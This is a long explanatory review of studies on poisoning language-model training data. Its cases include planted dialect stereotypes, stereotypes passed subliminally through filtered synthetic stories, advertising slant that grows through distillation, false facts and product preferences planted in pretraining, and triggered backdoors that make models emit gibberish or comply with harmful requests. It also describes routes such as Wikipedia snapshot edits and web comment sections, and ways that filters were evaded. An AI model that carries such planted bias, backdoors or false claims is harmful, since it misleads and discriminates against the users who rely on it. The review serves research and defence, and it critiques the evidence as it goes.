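Toxicity scores mainly measure abusive wording, so they can miss stereotypes expressed politely. For example, a chatbot might advise a student who writes in dialect to look for a sports scholarship, and one who writes in standard English to study engineering. A toxicity filter would pass both answers because they are friendly and might be useful. The bias is obvious only to someone who compares them.

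Abbas and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o read the answers. For each answer, GPT-4o marked which of ten listed stereotypes it reflected, if any, and rated its bias from 1 to 5. These results often disagreed with the toxicity scores. With 50 poisoned examples in the larger set, the smaller Llama had a toxicity score of 0.96, close to the clean model's 0.60, but GPT-4o still found stereotypes in its answers, most often about fried chicken and about being unintelligent or lazy. With 40 poisoned examples, a small Qwen model scored only 0.8 for toxicity, but GPT-4o found stereotypes in 40% of its answers. Qwen's toxicity scores may be too low, though, because it sometimes answered in Chinese.

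It is much less clear how many of these stereotypes came from the poisoning, because the paper's tables of stereotypes start at four poisoned examples and have no row for a clean model. For Qwen, the share of stereotyped answers stayed between 32% and 42% as the number of poisoned examples rose from 4 to 200. For Mistral, it stayed between 34% and 50%, and it was the same with 200 poisoned examples in the smaller set as with four. GPT-4o might have labeled a third of the answers from any model as stereotyped. The larger Llama reached 72% with 200 poisoned examples in the smaller set, which looks more like a real effect.

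The instructions to GPT-4o could have raised all these figures. Abbas and colleagues asked it how biased each answer was "toward Black individuals" and listed the stereotypes to look for, which revealed what they expected to find. They say they chose the word "Black" because models had been less guarded when prompts contained it. That would be a reason to use the word in questions to the poisoned models, but GPT-4o was only marking their answers.

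The missing baseline matters because ordinary chatbots already treat dialects differently, without planted data. The German broadcaster DW describes a 2024 test by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, in which ChatGPT's replies to varieties of English from places such as India, Ireland and Nigeria were 18% worse for stereotyping and 25% worse for demeaning content than its replies to American or British English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) found that six unpoisoned models with 14 billion to 70 billion parameters favored standard English when continuing a text, even if the text began in African American English, which more than 30 million people speak.

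The warning about toxicity filters doesn't depend on a baseline. If GPT-4o was right about even some of the answers, a model can give stereotyped answers while its toxicity score stays near zero, whether the stereotypes came from an attacker or from the web.

### Bias from text that never mentions the group

The stereotypes were written in the dialect experiment's poisoned examples, so someone who read all the training data could have found them. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by removing every reference to the target group from ordinary-looking stories and computer code. Models trained on this material became more biased against that group.

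Their method builds on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output although the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait. For example, a teacher with a preference for owls can pass it on through lists of numbers. Cho and colleagues wanted to know whether social stereotypes would spread in the same way, through the kinds of text that developers really do generate for training. They worked in three steps:

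1. They trained a teacher on about 6,000 examples of subtly dangerous advice about extreme sports, such as skipping most of the training before a skydive. Narrow training of this kind can make a model behave worse on many unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. It made the teacher less likely to refuse the next step.
2. They gave the teacher a hidden instruction that stated a stereotype as fact, such as "Poor people are poor because they are lazy." It then answered thousands of ordinary requests for stories, code or solutions to maths problems. A keyword filter deleted answers that named the target group, and a second model deleted those that referred to it indirectly.
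3. They trained a student model on what was left, which for stories was at most 3,700 examples per stereotype. The student never received the hidden instruction.

One story written by a teacher model with an instruction about Muslims is a romance between a boy who controls fire and a girl who controls ice. Another text is a correct function for converting letters to uppercase, and nothing in either text would make a reader think of religion.

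### How the bias could get through

To explain the transfer, Cho and colleagues use a regularity in language models that other researchers reported in 2026 and named log-linearity:

log p(r | q, s) ≈ ψ(s) · φ(q, r)

Here p is the probability that a model with instruction s gives response r to request q. ψ(s) is a list of numbers that represents the instruction, and φ(q, r) is a list that represents the request and response together. The dot product combines the two lists into one number, as matrix factorisation does for users and films. The larger this number, the better the response matches the instruction and the more likely the model is to give it.

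An instruction about laziness makes the teacher slightly more likely to write some love stories than others, even if no story is about work or money. On average, its stories fit the instruction a little better than stories written without it. Training on them changes the student's weights so that other text that fits the instruction also becomes more likely, roughly as if the student had been given a weak version of the instruction.

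If the instruction raises the chance of a phrase appearing in each story from 50% to 52%, the phrase would appear in about 1,924 of 3,700 stories instead of 1,850. No reader would notice 74 extra uses, but training responds to tendencies across the whole dataset, and thousands of phrases could shift by similarly small amounts.

Cho and colleagues also mention a related theory that a model's internal representations link some words, so making one word more likely also raises the probability of those linked to it. They say they haven't fully worked out the mechanism.

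### How much more biased the students became

The main test used BBQ, a set of questions about social groups. Many of its questions leave out the information needed to answer them. For instance, a question may ask which of two people committed a crime, although the text gives no evidence against either. The correct answer is then "unknown". The researchers scored each model as follows:

score = (S − A) / (S + A) × (1 − accuracy) × 100

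S is the number of answers that follow the stereotype, A is the number that go against it, and accuracy is the share of "unknown" answers. If a model gives 40 unknown, 45 stereotyped and 15 opposite answers to 100 questions, its score is 30/60 × 0.6 × 100, or 30. The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of opposite ones.

After training on the filtered stories, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 48.8 for the stereotype of Muslims as dangerous, up from 2.4. Averaged over four stereotypes, scores rose by 25.2 points for Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. These increases are measured at the point in training when the bias was highest, which exaggerates the effect somewhat. Llama's average increase was 21.6 points when every stereotype was measured after the third pass through the data.

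The change was also specific to certain groups. At that third pass, Llama's score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while its average score for other religious groups fell by 3. Its score for poor people rose by 21.9 points, and its score for rich people fell by 15.8. A general loss of caution would probably have raised the scores for all groups.

Cho and colleagues then asked the Llama students open questions, such as why some people stay poor all their lives. GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the planted bias, and a score of 50 or more counted as biased. The untouched model had listed causes of poverty, including education and economic resources. The student trained on "lazy" data answered, "It's usually due to laziness or a lack of motivation." The table's last column gives the rise for other students, whose teachers were instructed to believe the opposite trait.

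| Planted stereotype | Biased answers, untouched model | Biased answers, student | Rise | Opposite trait | Rise with the opposite trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims are dangerous | 20.4% | 46.8% | 26.4 points | Safe | 2.4 points |
| Black people are athletic, not intelligent | 20.4% | 70.0% | 49.6 points | Academic | 3.6 points |
| Poor people are lazy | 18.8% | 80.4% | 61.6 points | Diligent | 4.6 points |

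The students for the opposite traits hardly changed, even though they had the same kind of training on the same kind of stories, so the large rises must depend on the content of the hidden instruction. Cho and colleagues think that training strengthens associations the model already has from pretraining, where text that describes poor people as lazy is presumably more common than text that describes them as diligent.

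They also argue that the small rises for opposite traits prove that the method can plant a new bias as well as bring out an old one. That is hard to accept, because chance alone could easily produce any one of the three small rises with about 500 answers per model, the number suggested by percentages that are all multiples of 0.2. On this evidence, an attacker could make a model much more likely to express a common prejudice but would struggle to make it express an unusual opinion.

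### What the transfer needs

Cho and colleagues varied the conditions to see what the transfer depends on, and the type of text made a large difference. Stories had the strongest effect, and code raised the bias score by an average of 7.9 points across the three models. Maths had no meaningful effect, and no student trained on it gained more than 2.5 points. The hidden instruction can influence many more choices in a story than in a correct solution to an equation.

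The teacher's earlier training on bad sports advice was also necessary. When a normal teacher wrote the stories, the student's bias score fell by 3 to 7 points. When the teacher trained on bad advice wrote them without a hidden instruction, the student's score rose by only 4.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the full method.

It is not obvious why a normal teacher with the same instruction has no such effect. The researchers stress that the bad advice made the teacher more willing to cooperate, but the normal teacher refused only 8.9% of the story requests, and the filters removed refusals anyway. Perhaps a normal model also writes stories that subtly lean against the instruction.

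The stereotypes usually transferred strongly only when the student belonged to the same model family as the teacher. Mistral rose by an average of 19.3 points with stories from a Mistral teacher but by only 6.6 with stories from a Llama teacher. OLMo rose by 13.5 points with its own family's stories and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. This fits the proposed mechanism, since the small preferences that an instruction produces in one model may not mean the same thing in another. The one large exception was Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, which gained 23.2 points on the Muslim stereotype from Llama's stories but only 11 from its own family's. Cho and colleagues suggest that Llama was less restrained than Qwen when it wrote the stories and so left a stronger signal.

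On the other three stereotypes, Qwen3's scores changed little or fell. Before training, it had answered "unknown" to 94% to 100% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 30% to 40% for Llama. Thorough safety training may therefore partly protect a student model.

Cho and colleagues regard these conditions as easy to meet. An attacker can certainly prepare a bad teacher cheaply, and could guess the student's family without much difficulty because a few open model families are very popular. But the students trained only on the teacher's output, so the poisoning rate in this stage was 100%. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the stories made up 1% of a larger dataset. The signal in each story is so weak that ordinary text might dilute it more than it dilutes openly slanted answers.

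### Was the text really harmless?

Two safety filters, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, checked about 30,000 of the teachers' examples and flagged none for the planted stereotypes. They flagged a few hundred for other reasons, and some of these were clearly harmful. When a user asked for help with a three-line poem about nature, the teacher recommended Adolf Hitler's landscape paintings. In the data meant to carry the stereotype about Black people, it advised a horror writer to base a story entirely on ethnic stereotypes.

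Qwen3Guard put 92 of the 14,800 stories (0.6%) in its category for unethical acts, which includes discrimination. Other experiments have shown that openly slanted examples can have an effect at such rates. These 92 stories might explain part of the students' general loss of restraint, but they can't easily explain why one student became prejudiced against Muslims and another against the poor, because none mentioned the stereotype that the researchers were planting.

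The claim that the training left the students' general abilities almost unchanged is doubtful. The paper reports changes of between −0.12 and +0.05 percentage points on three standard tests of science, school maths and programming. The programming test has fewer than 1,000 problems, so each problem changes the score by at least 0.1 points, and a single run could not produce the reported changes of 0.03 to 0.05. The figures are probably fractions mislabelled as percentage points. In that case, Llama's score fell by 12 points in science and 9 in maths. A developer would notice that drop, but it would not point to a bias, since training only on stories could make any model worse at science.

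The mathematics that explains the transfer can also help screen a dataset before training. A tester writes down a suspected stereotype and measures how much more probable each example becomes when a model is given that sentence as an instruction. The tester repeats this with 20 harmless sentences of the same form. One harmless counterpart to "Muslims are inherently violent and dangerous" was "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable". The dataset is suspicious if the average increase for the suspected sentence is more than three standard deviations above the mean for the harmless ones.

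This screen caught 15 of 24 biased datasets and wrongly flagged none of 12 neutral ones. It found the stereotype about Muslims every time but the one about male leadership only once in six tries, in line with how strongly each had affected the students. But the neutral datasets all came from normal teachers, so the test doesn't show whether the screen would wrongly flag text from a teacher that was merely careless. The screen also requires the tester to guess the stereotype and to have the model that wrote the data. When a different model did the scoring, some neutral datasets looked strongly biased.

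### Slant that grows in distillation

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with much less power than Cho and colleagues, who controlled the teacher completely. The attack, called Biased-Roots, assumes that a few contractors slip slanted examples into the teacher's instruction tuning data. The attacker doesn't tamper with the student or know what kind of model it is.

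In most of the tests, the slant was an advertisement for Gibble, an invented company. In one example, a customer complains that a product's thin glass broke and cut their feet. The poisoned model summarises the complaint correctly, then recommends looking for alternatives on Gibble Shopping. Chaudhari and colleagues did not test stereotypes or political slant, because their organisations' rules prevented it. They used two substitutes for political narratives. They made models set children's poems in the United States, whatever the title, and recommend meat dishes when summarising recipe reviews.

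The researchers trained a teacher model from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples covering 20 tasks. They then trained a student model with 2 billion parameters on the teacher's answers to 5,000 questions covering ten different tasks. In the narrow version of the attack, 25 of the teacher's 10,000 examples (0.25%) were review summaries containing an advertisement for Gibble. After training, the teacher advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither model mentioned Gibble on other tasks.

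These averages come from three runs that varied by seven to ten points, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that slant grows in the student. But the same growth appeared with other models and other kinds of slant, which makes the finding much more convincing.

| Planted behaviour | Teacher | Student | Teacher's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibble advertisement | Gemma 2, 9B | Gemma 2, 2B | 69.4% | 76.9% |
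| Gibble advertisement | Qwen2, 14B | Gemma 2, 2B | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| Gibble advertisement | Gemma 2, 9B | Qwen2, 7B | 55.6% | 74.6% |
| Link to a fraudulent website | Gemma 2, 9B | Qwen2, 7B | 82.8% | 92.2% |
| Poems set in the United States | Gemma 2, 9B | Qwen2, 7B | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Meat dishes in recipe summaries | Gemma 2, 9B | Qwen2, 7B | 46.8% | 72.4% |

Much of this growth comes from the student receiving more slanted examples than the teacher did. The attacker gave the teacher only 25, but the teacher then generated 500 review summaries for the student. If 69.4% of these contained advertising, the student received about 347 slanted examples, or 7% of its training data.

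The attack was also easier than it seems from the 0.25% figure. The attacker chose a task that was not among the teacher's ordinary tasks, so the 25 slanted summaries were the only review summaries in its new training data. The same lack of competing examples helped the attacks on tone. But the attacker had to know which tasks the developer would later teach the student, and have sample questions for at least one of them. An insider at a data supplier might know this, but an outsider would have to guess.

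A broader version of the attack used 50 poisoned examples spread over the student's tasks. The teacher advertised Gibble in 69.2% of its answers on those tasks and 5.6% of its answers on 50 tasks that neither model had trained on. The student did so in 73.6% of its answers on its own tasks and 33.4% on the unfamiliar ones. At the teacher's rate of 69.2%, about 3,460 of the student's 5,000 training examples contained an advertisement, which could have taught it to advertise in answers to almost any question.

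Chaudhari and colleagues also report growth of up to 29 times, from a teacher model that advertised in 1.6% of its answers on new tasks to a student that advertised in 46.8%. With 500 test answers, that is a rise from 8 to 234, so the multiple depends heavily on a small starting count. But the teacher's low rate is a practical problem, because a developer who checked it on unfamiliar tasks might see a handful of odd answers and approve it, then get a student that advertised in nearly half its answers on such tasks.

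Slant passed easily between model families here, unlike most of the hidden bias in Cho and colleagues' stories, probably because the advertisements are visible in the text and any model can learn to copy words. In principle, a filter could also detect visible slant.

The filters that Chaudhari and colleagues tried did not find it. To write the poisoned examples, they had one model add the advertisement and another rate how biased the result looked and say why. The first model then rewrote its answer to lower the rating, over several rounds. They tested the finished examples against several defences:

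- Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so unusually high values can reveal strange or garbled examples. The slanted answers averaged 7.8 and the ordinary ones 14.1, so a filter that removed surprising text would have removed ordinary answers first.
- A toxicity detector scored both the slanted and the ordinary answers at 0%.
- A test for negative language about people found it in 32.9% of the slanted answers and 61.4% of the ordinary ones, and a test for hurtful phrases found almost no difference.
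- A larger Qwen model rated the bias of each example from 1 to 10, without knowing what to look for. It gave the slanted examples the same low scores as ordinary ones.

The toxicity and language tests weren't designed to find advertising, so their failure to detect the attack is only weak evidence of its quality. The Qwen model's failure is more serious because its instructions covered many kinds of bias. General scores on five school and university subjects didn't reveal the attack either.

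Chaudhari and colleagues recommend that developers write rules for each task and have a model check every training example against them. A rule that review summaries must not suggest other products would catch the Gibble examples even if nobody suspected Gibble. The researchers have not tested this approach, and someone has to think of the right rule for every task. The check would also miss the love story about fire and ice, because it breaks no rule that a developer could reasonably write for stories.

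## False facts and product preferences in pretraining data

Few outsiders can reach the data that developers use for instruction tuning, but anyone can publish a web page that may end up in pretraining data. A slanted page there is one of a vast number of documents, and later post-training may remove its effect. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted claims could survive both dilution and post-training in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*.

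### A hundred planted comparisons

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch in five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of training text. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 100 million.

The researchers planted 100 comparisons. Fifty were between competing products, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and the researchers chose the favoured product at random. The other 50 made false factual claims, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant, and that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar.

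For each comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions and two answers to each, one that agreed with the planted claim and one that contradicted it. The researchers added 40 of the questions to the training data, each with the answer that agreed with the claim, and kept the other ten for testing so that a model could not succeed by repeating memorised exchanges.

The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. They used the layouts of five existing chatbots but not the layout that the researchers later used in post-training, because an outsider would not know it. The planted comparisons had no trigger beyond their subject, so they could affect anyone who asked about the two products. In the paper's other three attacks, the researchers tried to make the models respond to a secret string by producing gibberish, repeating their instructions or complying with harmful requests.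 The first two attacks worked, but in the third, the string did not make the models measurably more likely to give unsafe answers after post-training.

After pretraining, the researchers turned each model into a chatbot using clean data. They trained it on example conversations and then used preference learning to make it more helpful and safer.

Even at a rate of 0.1%, the planted text could be repeated many times. All 100 comparisons appear to have shared the 100 million poisoned tokens, so each had about a million, or 25,000 for each of its 40 questions. If a question and its answer take 50 tokens, each model was trained on every planted exchange about 500 times. A real attacker would probably need more varied wording, because developers usually remove duplicates.

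### How the researchers measured a belief

Zhang and colleagues did not count how often the chatbots stated a planted claim. They gave each model a held-out question and calculated the probability of two prepared answers. Where the planted claim favoured HP printers over Epson printers, the attack succeeded if

p(answer that prefers HP) > p(answer that prefers Epson)

The score is the share of tests in which the planted answer is more probable. Each model had 500 tests on products and 500 on facts, with ten questions on each of 50 comparisons per category. The effect of the poisoning is the difference between the poisoned model's score and the clean model's score.

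This test can detect a preference that rarely shows in a model's writing, but it shows only which of the two answers is more likely, not by how much. Suppose a clean model gives the planted answer a probability of 0.0010 and the opposite answer 0.0011. If poisoning raises the planted answer's probability to 0.0012, the poisoning counts as a success. But both the clean and the poisoned model would write something else more than 99% of the time, perhaps that each brand has its strengths.

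The poisoned models gave the planted answer the higher probability more often than the clean models did, for both products and facts, and the difference remained after both steps of post-training. Zhang and colleagues chart the increases without printing the values, but the chart's scale ends at 25 percentage points, so the poisoning produced a net switch to the planted answer in at most about a quarter of the tests.

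When the researchers asked the post-trained 7-billion-parameter model whether Texas was larger than California, it wrote that Texas was slightly smaller and gave areas of 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. Both figures are wrong, and Texas is about 60% larger. The invented figures might make the false claim more convincing to a user. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such answers occur.

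### The 0.001% result, and a later test at that rate

The 0.001% poisoning rate in the paper's abstract is for an attack that makes the model produce random characters in response to a secret string, not for one that changes its beliefs. Pretraining is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues tried lower rates only with this attack, their most powerful. It still clearly worked after post-training when one token in 100,000 was poisoned. They never planted a single comparison on its own at that rate, although each of their 100 comparisons seems to have made up about 0.001% of the data.

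Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did test beliefs at lower rates. They used three of the earlier product comparisons: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each, they wrote 60 questions with slanted answers, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. They planted one comparison at a time in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean instruction data. They again scored the models by comparing the probabilities of two opposite answers.

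The table shows how many percentage points the score rose compared with a clean model of the same size. The clean models scored between 51% and 57%, close to the 50% expected from a model with no preference.

| Model size | 0.001% poisoned, before instruction tuning | 0.1% poisoned, before | 0.001% poisoned, after | 0.1% poisoned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
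| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, even the lowest rate had a clear effect on the two largest models, but instruction tuning removed most of it. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In those two, using a hundred times as much poison barely changed the final result. Shifts of one to three points are weak evidence of any lasting effect, since they come from 20 test questions for each of three comparisons.

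These results are hard to reconcile with the persistence that Zhang and colleagues found. The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference. At a rate of 0.1%, the largest model in the later study was trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens on a single comparison, against about one million in the earlier study. The post-training data is a more likely reason. Zhang and colleagues used two older public conversation datasets, while Graf and colleagues used parts of a newer one. Neither team tried the other's data on its own poisoned models, so this remains a guess.

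A modest average shift toward false answers could also come from a few claims that flipped completely and many that hardly moved. *Layer of Truth* (2025) followed false facts through continued pretraining, in which a finished model gets further training on new text. A model's preference usually stayed level for a long time and then switched abruptly to the false answer. With full poisoning, the preference visibly shifted after about 100,000 tokens. Preferences shifted much more for some facts than for others, even with identical exposure.

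### How much of Wikipedia an attacker could alter

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a pretraining dataset, and they use Wikipedia as their example. Its volunteers remove a lot of vandalism, but developers typically train on a downloaded snapshot, which keeps whatever each article contained when it was copied, even if a volunteer corrected the article a minute later.

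Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this by making temporary edits just before the snapshot. They estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. In the dataset for OLMo, the open model whose training Zhang and colleagues copied, Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the data. The exposed share is therefore:

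0.065 × 0.043 = 0.0028, or about 0.28%

Zhang and colleagues give 0.27%, probably because they rounded the inputs. Either figure is nearly three times the rate in their experiment.

That calculation gives an upper limit on what an attacker could do through Wikipedia, and a real attack would probably achieve much less. 6.5% of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles is about 450,000. Somebody would almost certainly notice hostile edits to that many articles, and Wikipedia could withdraw the snapshot. Wikipedia could also copy articles in random order to make the timing harder to predict, or leave out edits that volunteers have not had time to check. Developers could compare two snapshots and discard text that appears in only one.

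The exposed share also depends on how much Wikipedia a developer uses. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version of the collection, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004% of documents. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because a long article counts as one document but contains many tokens, and because developers who trust Wikipedia sometimes repeat it in training. Copies of altered articles on other sites would raise the exposure further.

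### Slanted comments on ordinary websites

Graf and colleagues looked for a route through the rest of the web and settled on comment sections. To estimate how often a planted comment would reach a training set, they multiplied three probabilities:

- 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled web pages had comments.
- 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the plain text from the page.
- 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters for language, quality and other basic properties used for Dolma 3.

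The product is 0.13%, or about one page in 750. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final dataset, an attacker picking pages at random would have to try about 190,000. But an attacker would presumably look for pages with comment sections first, which removes the 3.4% factor and reduces the number to about 6,300 pages. Automated posting could easily cover that many.

The researchers replaced existing comments with slanted text in saved copies of pages and tested automated posting on sites they ran themselves. They posted nothing on real websites, which might block more of the posts. Only about 23% of the pages with comments had forms that people could use without an account. The researchers also tested programmatic advertisements as an alternative, but these wouldn't help an attacker because their text never reached the extracted pages.

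Graf and colleagues' comparison with Wikipedia, which accounts for less than 0.13% of Dolma 3, makes the threat look larger than it is. An attacker would have to comment on every suitable page on the web to reach 0.13% of documents. The planted exchanges also averaged fewer than 40 words, so their share of tokens would be much smaller. But as the researchers warn, an attacker might saturate the training text in a language with little material online.

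The filters mostly removed pages for low quality, regardless of what the comments said. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with slanted ones. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When the researchers tried this with GPT-4o mini, planted gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and slanted product claims in 65.3%. A claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault reads like normal writing, so nothing obvious marks it for removal.

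A government that publishes openly through state media doesn't need any of these methods, and a chatbot that searches the web can retrieve a false page without being trained on it.

### Vaccine misinformation

Alber and colleagues tested the effect of false medical claims in training data, which can do more harm than a preference for one printer. Their team at the New York health system NYU Langone, which includes the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They worked with The Pile, a common training dataset that includes medical literature, and used AI to generate 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours.

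In their best-known test, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding of "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", which could mean a rise of 4.8 percentage points or a relative increase of 4.8%. If a clean model gave harmful answers to 20% of the test prompts, the first would bring this to 24.8% and the second to about 21%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, adds that the prompts were adversarial, meaning they were designed to draw out harmful answers. Patients asking ordinary questions might see a smaller change.

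The 2,000 articles made up a far larger share of the text on their subject than of the whole dataset, as did the slanted examples about Joe Biden in Alpaca's training data.

The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review from August 2026, concludes that developers and hospitals can't rely on benchmark scores as their main sign of safety. But it considers poisoned training data a less pressing problem for many deployed tools than hostile instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note that the model reads while answering.

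Alber and colleagues' defence checks a model's answers instead of its training data. It uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that links related medical concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software extracts the medical claims from an answer and flags those that the graph doesn't support. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful.

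The check doesn't require anyone to know which false claim an attacker planted. It also works the same way whether a false claim came from an attacker, an honest mistake on the web or the model itself. But it only works for subjects that have a reliable database of accepted facts. It could flag a false claim that a vaccine causes a disease, but it can't be used to decide whether Boeing or Airbus makes the better aircraft. It could also flag a sound medical finding that is too recent to be in the database.

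### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to poison models at every size they tested. If an attacker instead needed a fixed share of the data, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 100 million tokens in a dataset of 100 billion and 10 billion in a dataset of 10 trillion.

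The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Most were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack again aimed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. An example published by Anthropic, which took part in the research, starts with a sentence about how plant cells absorb phosphate.

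The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the poisoned share of tokens fell from 0.0035% in the 600-million-parameter model to 0.00016% in the largest. Training the two smaller sizes on half or twice the usual amount of text made little difference.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They found it again when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In that test, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

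All these attacks used triggers, which may be why extra clean text had so little effect. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives a model no examples of how to respond normally when the trigger appears. But ordinary text often contradicts a false fact. A dataset ten times as large will contain roughly ten times as many pages that call Everest the highest mountain, so 250 documents claiming it is Mont Blanc might have no effect. Product preferences probably fall between triggers and false facts, since few pages compare the roadside assistance of Citroën and Renault.

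Souly and colleagues don't claim that their figure of 250 documents applies to beliefs, and they leave other behaviours to future work. They didn't test whether the planted gibberish would survive realistic post-training. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching attack. The models were small by current commercial standards, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would work in a dataset of many trillions of tokens.

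No 2026 study has clearly extended the fixed-number result to beliefs, but the results from Graf and colleagues allow a rough check. They fixed the share of poisoned tokens rather than the number, but their larger models were trained on more text, so some pairs of models received similar amounts of poison and very different amounts of clean text. Each row below shows one such pair, in which the larger model had roughly ten times as much clean text as the smaller one. The shifts are in percentage points, with the smaller model first.

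| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model | Shifts before instruction tuning | Shifts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million, 0.01% | 709 million, 0.001% | 9.5 and 11.1 | 5.5 and 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million, 0.01% | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 16.0 and 11.2 | 5.3 and 2.3 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 709 million, 0.01% | 18.6 and 17.6 | 7.4 and 2.7 |
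| 5 to 6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 20.1 and 18.7 | 5.6 and 3.3 |

Before instruction tuning, the shifts in three of the four rows are within two points of each other. This suggests that the number of poisoned tokens may matter more than their share for product preferences too. After instruction tuning, however, the same amount of poison had at most slightly more than half as much effect on the larger model as on the smaller one in every row. The comparison also covers only three pairs of companies and no false facts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) instead examines whether poisoned pretraining data can make an AI agent carry out a planted action.

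### Are larger models easier to poison?

Studies of model size seem to contradict one another partly because they hold different things constant. Bowen and colleagues gave every model the same fine-tuning data, and their larger models tended to pick up more of the slant. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text and found no change with size. Souly and colleagues consider the two findings compatible because a larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, which would offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

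Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and how much poisoning changed models' beliefs. Only the attack that made models repeat their instructions worked better on larger models. The team trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, or about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. The largest models were therefore much less thoroughly trained, which the researchers suggest may have hidden a trend. In *Layer of Truth*, models of every size gave the false answer more than 55% of the time at the highest levels of poisoning, with a peak of about 64% at 7 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues also found no consistent effect of size in their post-training experiments, nor did Sun and colleagues in theirs.

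Studies disagree on whether slant lasts longer in larger models. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which planted behaviour was more likely to survive safety training in large models. Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of their planted preferences. But Hubinger and colleagues planted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, and they did so after pretraining, when a model has little further training in which to lose it. The largest model that Graf and colleagues trained had only 1.3 billion parameters. Neither result is a good guide to how long a false belief from the web would last in a much larger model.

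## State-controlled media in training data

Governments that control the press openly put far more text online than the attackers in the earlier experiments did. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that this text already affects the answers of commercial chatbots. They report six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. They acknowledge that no single study proves the claim and that each result could have another cause.

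### State phrases on ordinary websites

The first study looked for Chinese state media in training data. The researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to scripts from the central government. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the combined collection "state-coordinated" media. They then searched for passages from this collection in CulturaX, an open dataset of web text with about 189 million Chinese documents.

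The researchers compared documents by their five-word sequences, using the same kind of similarity score that the hypothetical news site used for articles. Two documents that each contain 400 distinct sequences must share 80 of them to score 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs contained copied text, and the other judged that 95% did.

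About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The rate was about the same for documents that mentioned football or the weather, but it ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% for documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions.

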